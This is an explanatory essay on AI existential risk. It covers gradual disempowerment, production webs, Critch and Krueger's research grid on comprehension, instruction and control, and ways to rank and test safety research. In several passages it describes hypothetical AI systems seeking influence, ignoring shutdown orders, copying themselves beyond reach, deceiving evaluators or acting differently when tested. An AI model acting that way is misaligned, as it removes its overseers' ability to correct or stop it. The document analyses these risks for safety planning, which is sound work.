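It is unclear whether people could manage so many systems safely, even if each obeyed its owner. Critch and Krueger cite the Internet Engineering Task Force as an encouraging precedent, because its members agree on the technical rules of the internet without a formal hierarchy. They cite the First World War as a discouraging one, because generals had machine guns and mustard gas but still used tactics that predated those weapons. They also imagine half of humanity suddenly becoming able to think a thousand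 times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but pollution could grow just as quickly, and many people might try to seize power during the upheaval. Critch and Krueger do not predict whether the outcome would be good or bad, but they think pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent the harms they expect.

### An economy without people

Many separate systems could together form an economy that no longer needs humans. In Critch and Krueger's example, idealists set up companies that run themselves, hoping to make finance, manufacturing or supply chains more efficient. Later, other automated companies take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, and sell raw materials to the first ones. If some combination of these companies can sustain and expand itself, people have nothing to offer in trade and lose their influence over the companies. The companies' waste and use of resources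 might then make the Earth uninhabitable, unless the leading companies agreed to protect people who contributed nothing to their output.

Companies work faster if they automate their own operations, and they complete deals faster if they trade with others that have done the same. A closed loop of automated companies could therefore form without anyone planning it. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called such a loop a "production web" in a 2023 paper. In 2024 Critch gave an "additional 50% chance" that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in this way and die out as a result, with most of the danger falling between 2030 and 2040. This is his personal judgement, and few of researchers' published estimates are as high.

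The companies in such an economy can count as one AI system, as Critch and Krueger use the term, even if they compete. It is harder to establish that this system is prepotent. Critch and Krueger write that the loss of trade leverage "could constitute prepotence", but people can do more to a company than refuse to trade with it. They can repeal the laws that let it own property, cut its power lines or dismantle its factories. An economy that does not need people is prepotent only if people also cannot stop it, whether because it defends itself, because they cannot live without it, or because it grows faster than they can dismantle it.

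Growth alone could make a technology unstoppable. Suppose an automated economy has a million sites and grows by 20% a year, and people acting together could dismantle 300,000 sites a year. At first the economy adds only 200,000 sites a year, so people could shrink it. After a little over two years of undisturbed growth, it has 1.5 million sites and adds 300,000 a year. If people start any later than that, the economy will outgrow their efforts by more each year unless they can dismantle sites faster.

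Treating the companies as one system helps an assessor notice a danger that no single company presents. It does not give anyone a way to stop them, because they have no common owner who could order a shutdown and no shared off switch. In Critch and Krueger's classification, this would be uncoordinated development.

### Many small harms and one collapse

Gradual change can also end in disaster without any AI system taking over. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligence with influence over almost every part of society. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in particular sectors. These disruptions make one another worse and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse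 from which it cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos and news have made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. The world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and disinformation keeps people from cooperating to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

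One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, and Vermeer's reasons for thinking that some people would survive almost any disaster apply here too. Kasirzadeh explains how a global crisis could begin more persuasively than why it would be permanent.

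The story also does not require prepotent AI. A blackout across three continents would switch off many of the AI systems that had contributed to it. Humanity would have to rebuild, but there might be no AI systems still running that people needed to stop. A policy that prevented only prepotent systems would not prevent this catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh considers a second objection, that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and recommends monitoring and computer simulations to find the points at which society becomes fragile, a task she leaves to later research. Until someone finds them, the hypothesis will be difficult to test, because her diagram of the process allows for temporary recoveries on the way to collapse, and so almost any run of good or bad years could fit it.

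### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues describe a future in which institutions keep working but gradually stop serving people. They think institutions serve people now partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because economies, states and cultures cannot function without human work and thought. If AI removes that dependence, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less power to make them do so.

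For over a century, about 60% of US national output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Companies make what people want because people earn money and spend it. If AI did the work, the income would go elsewhere, and companies would follow it. People might still live comfortably while controlling an ever smaller share of resources, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could not afford necessities. Early signs could be misleading, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

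Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and are often less answerable to their citizens. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. This suggests that a country can keep such institutions even if it depends less on its citizens' taxes. Norway's example is less reassuring for a country that also replaces its officials and police with machines, which Norway never did.

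Culture depends on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep such ideas circulating. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in a model from another company. The harm was small, and Sydney spread largely because it fascinated people, so people were still selecting which ideas survived.

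Redistribution would use the state to correct the economy, but Kulveit and colleagues conclude that it would shift the burden from one to the other without removing it. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could buy what they needed, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their work. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because many live on public money and still have great political influence through their votes. But they vote in states that need workers, soldiers and officials, and nobody has seen how much influence votes would give people in a state that needs none of them.

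### How slow change could end suddenly

Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that any AI system seeks power. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes one danger that arises without power-seeking systems and another that they would cause.

The first danger is that AI will become much better at achieving what people can measure than what they want. A police force might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, for instance by making complaints harder to file. At first people would notice and choose better measures. As society became more complex, they would need AI for that job too, and its success would again depend on something easy to measure. Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and the loss of control would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying.

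The second danger is that training might produce systems that seek influence, because performing well in training would help a system gain it. Christiano does not know how often this would happen. He sees some hope in gradual training, which might make a system do roughly what its developers want before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. If influence-seeking systems became common, they would make themselves useful until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. A war or natural disaster might then set off a series of breakdowns. People could also lose control quietly. For example, a general might give an order and discover that an automated army ignores it.

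Learning from accidents might not prevent this. Christiano thinks governments may be unwilling to pay for expensive precautions until they see a serious warning. If engineers are good at catching small failures early, there may be no medium-sized failures to serve as that warning. His account is a forecast based on incentives, and he accepts that any precise version of it is very unlikely.

### Will slow adoption give people time to adapt?

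Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also expect AI's effects to unfold gradually, over decades, but are far more optimistic about them. They think existing institutions can keep people in control. By "normal technology" they mean that AI may transform society, as electricity and the internet did, and they reject the idea of AI as a separate species or an autonomous superintelligence. They intend the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology.

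Their argument depends on the gap between an invention and its use. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes inventing a method, such as a language model, from developing products, such as a code editor that uses the model. Diffusion comes afterwards, as people adopt the products and adapt to them. Testing a model therefore does not show that a product based on it will be useful. Similarly, American factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after many owners had reorganised their factories around the motors.

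If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, a sudden deployment that transforms the Earth is much less likely. A laboratory could invent a powerful system quickly, but mines, farms and hospitals would take years to adopt it. Governments could use that time to write rules and learn from mistakes. Slow adoption is a much weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, who already assume it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That reasoning is sound, but it is not by itself a reason to expect a later acceleration.

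The disagreement is about who would do the adapting. When factories installed electric motors, people redesigned the buildings, wrote the safety rules and negotiated the wages, and industry still needed them afterwards. Decades of slow change should protect human influence if organisations keep relying on people for such decisions, but if AI gradually takes over the decisions too, people will lose that influence and have time to get used to the loss.

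Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would get used to a gradual loss of influence. He objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it, above all organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Film and television writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the workers AI displaces may be better able to organise than earlier ones because many are highly skilled. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the European Union, China and the United States, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely.

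Jedlička draws analogies from history, so he does not test how much resistance would change the outcome. In his cases, the writers won limits on the use of AI in their contracts, but the machine breakers did not stop the spread of looms and threshing machines. The writers had leverage because studios still needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will lose this kind of leverage. They consider revolt, but think that AI could help governments predict and suppress it. Uneven adoption might preserve places where people keep their skills and influence, although they and Christiano expect countries that hold back to fall behind economically.

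Resistance might not make the future safer. Jedlička foresees possible conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that the expectation of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives.

### A decisive deployment and gradual change compared

The two kinds of danger differ in what people can know and do at each stage.

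| | One decisive deployment | Gradual change through many systems |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Mostly from tests before deployment | Years of signs, whose meaning people dispute |
| Learning from error | From weaker systems and simulations | From many real failures, while people can still act on them |
| Responsibility | The developer and whoever allowed the deployment | Spread among companies, governments and customers |
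| Last chance to act | Usually at or before deployment | A point that people may recognise only afterwards |
| Useful remedies | Testing, security and the power to forbid deployment | Monitoring across society, and protecting human skills, incomes and political power |

Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, with international monitoring of advanced AI, much as governments monitor nuclear technology. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses in the banking system. The two approaches could operate together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise suggests that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control comes after AI is developed, in how society integrates it and meets people's basic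 needs.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws, since people cannot control laws they do not understand. They also propose taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But these restrictions would reduce the benefits of AI, and the greater the loss, the stronger the incentive to evade them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI's influence mainly as stopgaps, and write that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

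Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience and reducing uncertainty about AI. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they argue that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal. Resilience is a sensible response to gradual change under either view, because a society that can run without a particular system can still remove it. Resilience offers less protection against a single deployment that spreads before anyone can respond.

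### One scenario, fast and slow

Suppose machines take over the world's food supply. In the fast version, after successful trials on a few farms, one company deploys a system that designs, builds and runs farms without human workers. Within a year, which may be implausibly fast, it produces most of the world's food so cheaply that other farms close. The directors then find that it keeps clearing forests for new farms and doesn't stop when they order it to. Everyone knows which company is responsible, but people had at most a few months to stop the system without causing a famine.

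In the slow version, thousands of farms and food companies adopt unrelated tools over 30 years. Human-run farms supply all the food at the start and lose three percentage points of the market each year. Suppose that, with strict rationing, people could survive on half the usual supply. For 16 years they could switch off every automated farm overnight and still have enough to eat. After 17 years human-run farms supply only 49%, and a sudden shutdown would cause a famine. People could still replace the machines over several years, as long as enough experienced farmers remained to teach others. Once those farmers die, gradual replacement becomes far harder too. Whether the network is then prepotent depends on whether people count as unable to stop it when stopping it would cause a famine.

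Signs of the change are visible throughout. Some people worry as farm jobs disappear, but nearly everyone is pleased that food gets cheaper. When a faulty tool ruins a harvest, its maker corrects the fault, and farmers trust automation more than before. Learning from the error makes the machines more reliable, which speeds up the loss of human-run farms.

A regulator with the power to forbid unsafe deployments might have prevented the fast version, but would probably approve every tool in the slow version because each one works. A law that kept human-run farms producing more than half of the food supply would preserve the option of a sudden shutdown, but farmers would lose money by obeying it, and countries without such a law could sell cheaper food.

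## How research priorities could be ordered

A regulator would need research on how to recognise unsafe deployments before it could forbid them. It would also need research on which skills and how much capacity people must preserve to keep enough farms in human hands. Money and researchers are limited, so funders have to choose between such projects, based partly on which danger they expect.

Critch and Krueger describe 29 directions, drawn from many parts of AI research, that could help humanity survive AI, but they expressly decline to rank them. For each one they explain how it might help, point to existing work and consider possible harmful side effects. Inclusion on the list is not a recommendation, because leaving out every direction with side effects would, they write, have resulted in "a very empty document".

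### The grid of 29 directions

Instead of ranking the directions, Critch and Krueger arrange them in a grid. Its columns are the abilities people need when they delegate a task to an AI system:

- Comprehension: understanding how the system works and what it will do.
- Instruction: conveying to the system what it should do.
- Control: keeping or regaining control when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by shutting the system down, repairing it or dismantling it.

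A manager needs the same abilities with an employee. She has to know what he can do, explain what she wants, and be able to cancel his access to the building if he starts to behave erratically. Critch and Krueger class unplugging a system as control because it overrides every other instruction, though it could also count as an instruction to stop.

The table's rows are divided by how many people delegate and to how many AI systems. A company or government counts as one person if it is united enough to act like one. Each cell gives the number of research directions in it.

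| Who delegates to what | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one system | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| One person, several systems | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Several people, one system | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Several people, several systems | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Twelve directions concern one person and one system, and only four concern several of both. These numbers reflect how much concrete work Critch and Krueger could identify, not how much each problem matters. For example, they propose no direction for controlling several systems on behalf of one person, though they describe serious problems with doing so. Shutting down one system may be safe when shutting down all of them is not, just as a hospital can cope if one doctor is ill but not if every doctor is. A partial shutdown can also be dangerous, as when the systems that direct air traffic stop working but planes flown by other systems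 keep taking off.

### Why progress on simple cases can do harm

Knowledge tends to carry over from the top left of the grid to the bottom right. Researchers who understand how one person can direct one system are better prepared to study several people or several systems, and eventually both. People can also more easily instruct a system they understand, and more easily control one they can both understand and instruct. This seems to be a reason to begin with one person and one system.

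But companies may deploy the results before anyone has studied the harder cases. Suppose researchers learn how to make a powerful AI system serve its owner reliably. Companies would have strong incentives to sell such systems to many owners, as the multiplicity thesis predicts, and nobody would know how the systems would affect one another. The discovery would help researchers who study such interactions, but society would also need their answers sooner. Critch and Krueger therefore distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. They observe that society usually learns from technologies it deploys too early, but that it could not learn from an error that caused extinction.

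This complicates the order of the work. Suppose researchers need four years to solve the simple case, and companies deploy the solution a year later. If the case of many people and many systems takes eight years, researchers would have to start on it three years before the simple one to finish by the time of deployment. They would then start without the findings from the simple case, which would help them most.

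Success with one person and one system could do harm in other ways. Competing developers might become more willing to deploy powerful systems, and users might lose skills as they delegated more of their work. Methods that work on weak systems could also create false confidence about stronger ones.

### Three directions and their side effects

The first of the 29 directions is transparency, which means letting people inspect how a system makes decisions or get explanations of them. People cannot rely on intuition for this, because AI systems fail in ways that people do not. Critch and Krueger cite a 2017 experiment on a network that classified small images with 86% accuracy. The experimenters could make it misclassify about 68% of the images by changing a single pixel in each. Better transparency might let developers discover before deployment that a system was prepotent or misaligned, and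 so prevent two of the five types of deployment that Critch and Krueger fear.

If developers reward a system for explanations that people find convincing, they may train it to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake. Critch and Krueger therefore want explanations that match the system's actual reasoning. They also worry that engineers will use transparency tools to build more complex systems than they otherwise could, and that the tools will then fail on systems close to prepotence. Transparency reduces the risk only if the tools improve faster than the systems become harder to understand.

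The ninth direction is shutdown and handoff. Switching off a system that is flying a plane would be disastrous, so the system has to hand the task to a person or another system. In one early experiment, researchers at the University of Southern California spent six months using a program called Electric Elves to schedule meetings and order meals. To determine whether to pass a decision to someone, the program balanced the likely quality of that person's decision against the risk of not getting a timely answer and the harm a delay would cause.

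General shutdown and handoff methods could help people regain control of a malfunctioning system. Regular handoff drills might also preserve human skills and give people paid work. But a method that returns control of a car to its driver may not work for air traffic control, where many people would have to take over together. Shutdown would also fail to stop a system that had already copied itself, because the copies would keep running elsewhere. By definition, no shutdown method that people can carry out works on a prepotent system. The research can therefore help only by keeping systems from becoming prepotent, so people have to build in the methods and practise them early.

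The 25th direction, shareable execution control, gives each of several parties control over part of a single system's operation. The simplest version is a program that runs only after several people have entered their passwords, but engineers could also physically divide the components of a trained system among its owners. In Critch and Krueger's example, two institutes each fear that the other will take risks with a new AI technology, so each gives the other some control over how it uses the technology. Parties that share control have less reason to race, and one party's unusual willingness to take risks is less likely to endanger everyone.

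Anyone who can shut down a system on which society depends can also threaten to do so. The number of parties who must agree to a shutdown matters a lot. Suppose ten parties share control, and each independently has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on any day and an 80% chance of recognising a real emergency.

| Parties needed for a shutdown | Chance of a false shutdown each day | Chance of a shutdown in a real emergency |
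|---|---|---|
| Any one | About 10% | Almost 100% |
| Any six | Almost 0% | About 97% |
| All ten | Almost 0% | About 11% |

A majority rule does best with these invented figures, but only because the parties judge independently. If all ten relied on the same faulty monitoring tool, they would all miss the emergency. Critch and Krueger suggest that some systems might need unanimous agreement while others should let any party order a shutdown, but they do not choose a rule.

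### Critch's scores

Critch and Krueger declined to rank their research directions, but a few months later Critch scored ten existing fields in *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020). He called the scores, each out of ten, "entirely subjective". They include educational value, which is how much a researcher who cares about human survival would learn from the field, and neglect, which is how far the field's technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks it should be.

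| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (making AI's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
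| Agent foundations (the theory of decision-makers) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training systems to interact) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness in new conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Critch thinks computer scientists can help most by preparing for what he calls *governance demands*, which are public and political pressures on how AI should affect society. Legislators rarely require something that looks impossible. A company can easily dismiss a demand as unrealistic if the necessary technique is ten years away, but that is harder once researchers have published the technique. He gives interpretability and social choice high scores, partly because they could make it practical to hold companies and their AI systems to account.

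Critch's low score for preference learning is more surprising, since a machine has to know what people want to serve them well. He expects companies to use the research mainly to sell products and advertisements. He extends the objection to alignment in general, which he thinks speeds up the deployment of powerful systems and so leaves less time to negotiate treaties on their use. About half of his motivation for writing the post was concern that aligning one system with one person is not enough to keep humanity safe.

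The objection that alignment research could speed up deployment is strong only if developers would otherwise wait. If they would deploy poorly aligned systems anyway, perhaps because they were racing, the research would make those systems safer without speeding up deployment much. If customers refuse to buy unreliable systems, the research could speed up deployment a great deal. Critch's scores also assume that companies will sell powerful AI widely. He accepts that he might be wrong about this and welcomes research on the case where only a few have it. Someone who expected a single dominant system would have good reason to score alignment much higher.

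The order also changes with time, even if nobody changes their mind about which fields are useful. If we multiply Critch's scores for helpfulness and neglect, which he does not do himself, accountability comes first in 2020 with 56 and interpretability second with 48. With his forecasts for 2030, accountability still leads with 40, but interpretability falls to 16 and shares fifth place, because he expected companies to invest in it for commercial reasons.

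### What 53 experts thought

Most agendas list priorities without ranking them. One example is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which scientists from many countries produced after a conference. To obtain a ranking, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so, each rating only areas they knew. They used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with two statements:

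- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. The table shows the ten highest scores, with the number of raters in brackets.

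| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
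| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Measuring how multiple agents behave together | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Security of multi-agent systems | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

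The exact order means little, because so few people rated each area. If one of the three people who gave the top area 5 for importance had given it 4, it would have fallen to third place, and a 3 would have put it sixth. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as directional. The broad pattern is more reliable than any single position. Tests and monitoring dominate the top of the list, and work on the mathematical theory of machine learning is near the bottom. Even this pattern may partly reflect who replied, because people rated their own specialities and nobody could check for favouritism in an anonymous survey.

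The budget in the second statement also affects the ranking. Controlling who can access a model scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so its promise is about 13. If a larger budget raised its tractability to 4.25, it would tie for third place. Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's control, which is directly relevant to replication, scored 4.00 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders with less than $10 million pay for independent tests, oversight tools and experiments with multiple agents, and that larger programmes lasting two to five years work on security. IAPS, the policy institute that published the survey, used it when proposing goals for a US government research plan. The first goal concerns the security and reliability of AI models, which makes sense because the government can spend far more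 than $10 million.

A newer agenda separates the two criteria. *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) presents a paper that the security company Irregular wrote with RAND and others, with advice from more than 20 experts. The most cost-effective priorities are shared resources, protocols for assessing systems and practices for responding to incidents, all of which the field lacks. The most important ones tend to need partnerships between governments and companies, or deep technical research, such as work to make *confidential computing* practical for wide use. Confidential computing protects data and models even while a computer is processing them. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, it likewise scored higher for importance (4.57) than for tractability (3.43). According to both sources, some of the most valuable security work is too large for a small funder.

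### Where the rankings disagree

A research area could earn the survey's top score for importance by preventing accidents that kill a few hundred people, even if it did nothing to prevent extinction. But Critch considers only risks as serious as extinction. He argues that rare failures matter because AI systems will repeat the same operations so often. Each operation has to be about 99.99994% safe for there to be a 55% chance that a million of them all avoid a catastrophe.

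Critch also marks fields down if companies might use them to deploy AI faster, whereas the survey's formula has no penalty for possible harm. One respondent worried that research on forecasting new abilities, the highest-ranked area, would also advance abilities that people could misuse. If enough others had shared that worry and the formula had accounted for it, the area might not have ranked first.

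O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and research on society, so they could not test Critch's high opinion of accountability. Managing conflicts between different values, the area closest to his computational social choice, came tenth, which partly supports his view. Interpretability did somewhat worse than he might have expected, since the area for validating and applying its methods came 13th.

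Critch's scores and the survey's results appear to conflict most over AI systems that interact. Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 for helpfulness, while three multi-agent areas were among the survey's top 11. But Critch was scoring research that trains AI systems to interact, which he feared would help companies deploy fleets of fast machines. The survey's areas concern measuring such systems and making them safer. Both results are consistent with the view that interactions between AI systems are dangerous and poorly understood.

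### How the expected scenario changes the order

People who agree on how well each research direction works may still rank them differently because they expect different futures. Suppose a funder has to choose between Direction A, which makes a single powerful system safer, and Direction B, which helps people keep their skills and influence. The invented figures below show by how many percentage points each would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe.

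| Direction | If one system is decisive | If change is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

Let *q* be the probability that one system is decisive. The expected benefit of A is 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*. The expected benefit of B is *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*. A is better if

1 + 3*q* > 3 − 2*q*,

which is true when *q* is above 40%.

Suppose A also hastens deployment, as Critch fears, and so loses its 1-point benefit in the gradual world. Its expected benefit falls to 4*q*, and it ranks first only if *q* is above 50%.

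| Probability that one system is decisive | Benefit of A | Benefit of A if it hastens deployment | Benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 45% | 2.35 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

If *q* is 45%, the order depends entirely on whether A hastens deployment. If faster deployment did even more harm, so that A added a percentage point of risk in the gradual world, the threshold would rise to about 57%. If A had no side effects but cost twice as much as B, it would offer more benefit for the money only if *q* were above about 71%.

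Nobody can measure *q* nearly this precisely, and there are more than two possible futures. For instance, many systems could transform the world quickly, and a research direction might do well in that future but badly in the other two. The calculation still helps people identify what they disagree about. Two funders who want to reduce existential risk may be arguing about the probability of a scenario, the effect of a research direction, or the harm from earlier deployment, and different evidence bears on each.

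A funder can also divide its money among several directions, since the first million dollars spent on a neglected direction will probably achieve more than the hundredth million spent on a popular one. Critch and Krueger suggest that their directions might at best form a hedged portfolio, but add that people may need to end work early on any that turn out to have serious side effects. Timing also matters, because a direction that needs ten years of work is of little use against a danger that arrives in five. Even effective measures can come too late, as they often did in RAND's model of economic rivalry.

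Some directions may deserve priority because they help in both worlds. Suppose Direction C reduces the risk by 2.5 points in either. It then beats both A and B whenever *q* is between 25% and 50%, though it is not the best choice for someone who is certain which world will occur. If A hastens deployment, C remains the best choice until *q* reaches 62.5%.

### Recognising prepotence in advance

Research on how to recognise prepotence before people lose control is a good candidate for priority, because people could miss their last chance to act whether or not a single AI system can decide humanity's long-term future.

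The 26th of Critch and Krueger's research directions addresses part of the problem by trying to work out what resources a group would need to build a prepotent system. Governments could then require outside oversight of any group that had those resources. The results would also help governments distinguish between work that is obviously safe, work that needs the developer's own precautions, work that needs an outside regulator, and work that nobody should do.

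Since nobody can safely build prepotent systems to study them, Critch and Krueger suggest starting with games. Researchers could measure how much extra speed or memory lets one learning system dominate another, and then look for a theory that predicts the winner without running the contest. They could later apply the theory to models of human thinking, to estimate when a system would learn too fast for society to adapt. They might also use it to tell when one group of people is about to become "relatively prepotent" over another, which would help governments worried about a decisive strategic advantage. But a theory based on games could underestimate what humanity can do, because games have fixed rules, whereas people who face a dangerous system can cut its power or change the law.

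The research itself could be dangerous. Experiments on dominance might select for AI systems that are good at dominating, and malicious groups could learn from published results what to acquire. Developers might also stay just below an official limit, as drivers do with a speed limit, so Critch and Krueger recommend setting the limit with that in mind.

Another approach is to ask an AI system how likely a new system is to be prepotent. Its answers would need to be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements it gave a 90% probability would turn out to be true. Researchers can check calibration on ordinary questions, but not on prepotence, because there are no past cases. They would have to assume that a system that is well calibrated on ordinary questions is also well calibrated on this one.

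The number of direct tests limits how much safety they can establish. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand successful shutdown drills would therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. Testers would need about five million trials without a failure, all under realistic conditions, to establish the level of safety in Critch's example of a million operations. Understanding why a system is safe could reduce the number of trials needed, which is one reason to value transparency.

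A system may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Critch and Krueger suggest that an independent institution could keep its most detailed models of human behaviour secret and use them to build simulated tests. If the models leaked, developers could train their systems to pass the tests without making them safer.

False alarms would be common even with a good test. Suppose one in 1,000 new systems would become prepotent, and a test catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the others. Fewer than one in 50 flagged systems would be dangerous, and the test would still miss one dangerous system in ten. That many false alarms would be acceptable if a flag led only to closer study, but developers would soon resent a rule that banned every flagged system.

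Companies' safety thresholds screen models in a similar way, by requiring stronger safeguards for those with particular abilities. Palisade's researchers reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now give less weight to replication, one of the three capabilities that Critch and Krueger link to prepotence. Even a threshold that covered all three would be an incomplete test for prepotence, because it would measure only the model. Whether people can stop a system also depends on where they have installed it, what would fail without it and who still knows how to do its work.

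Under controlled conditions, testers could measure these things by switching off an AI system that helps run a water supply or electricity grid and timing how long people take to restore the service by hand. They would have to repeat the exercise every few years because experienced staff retire.
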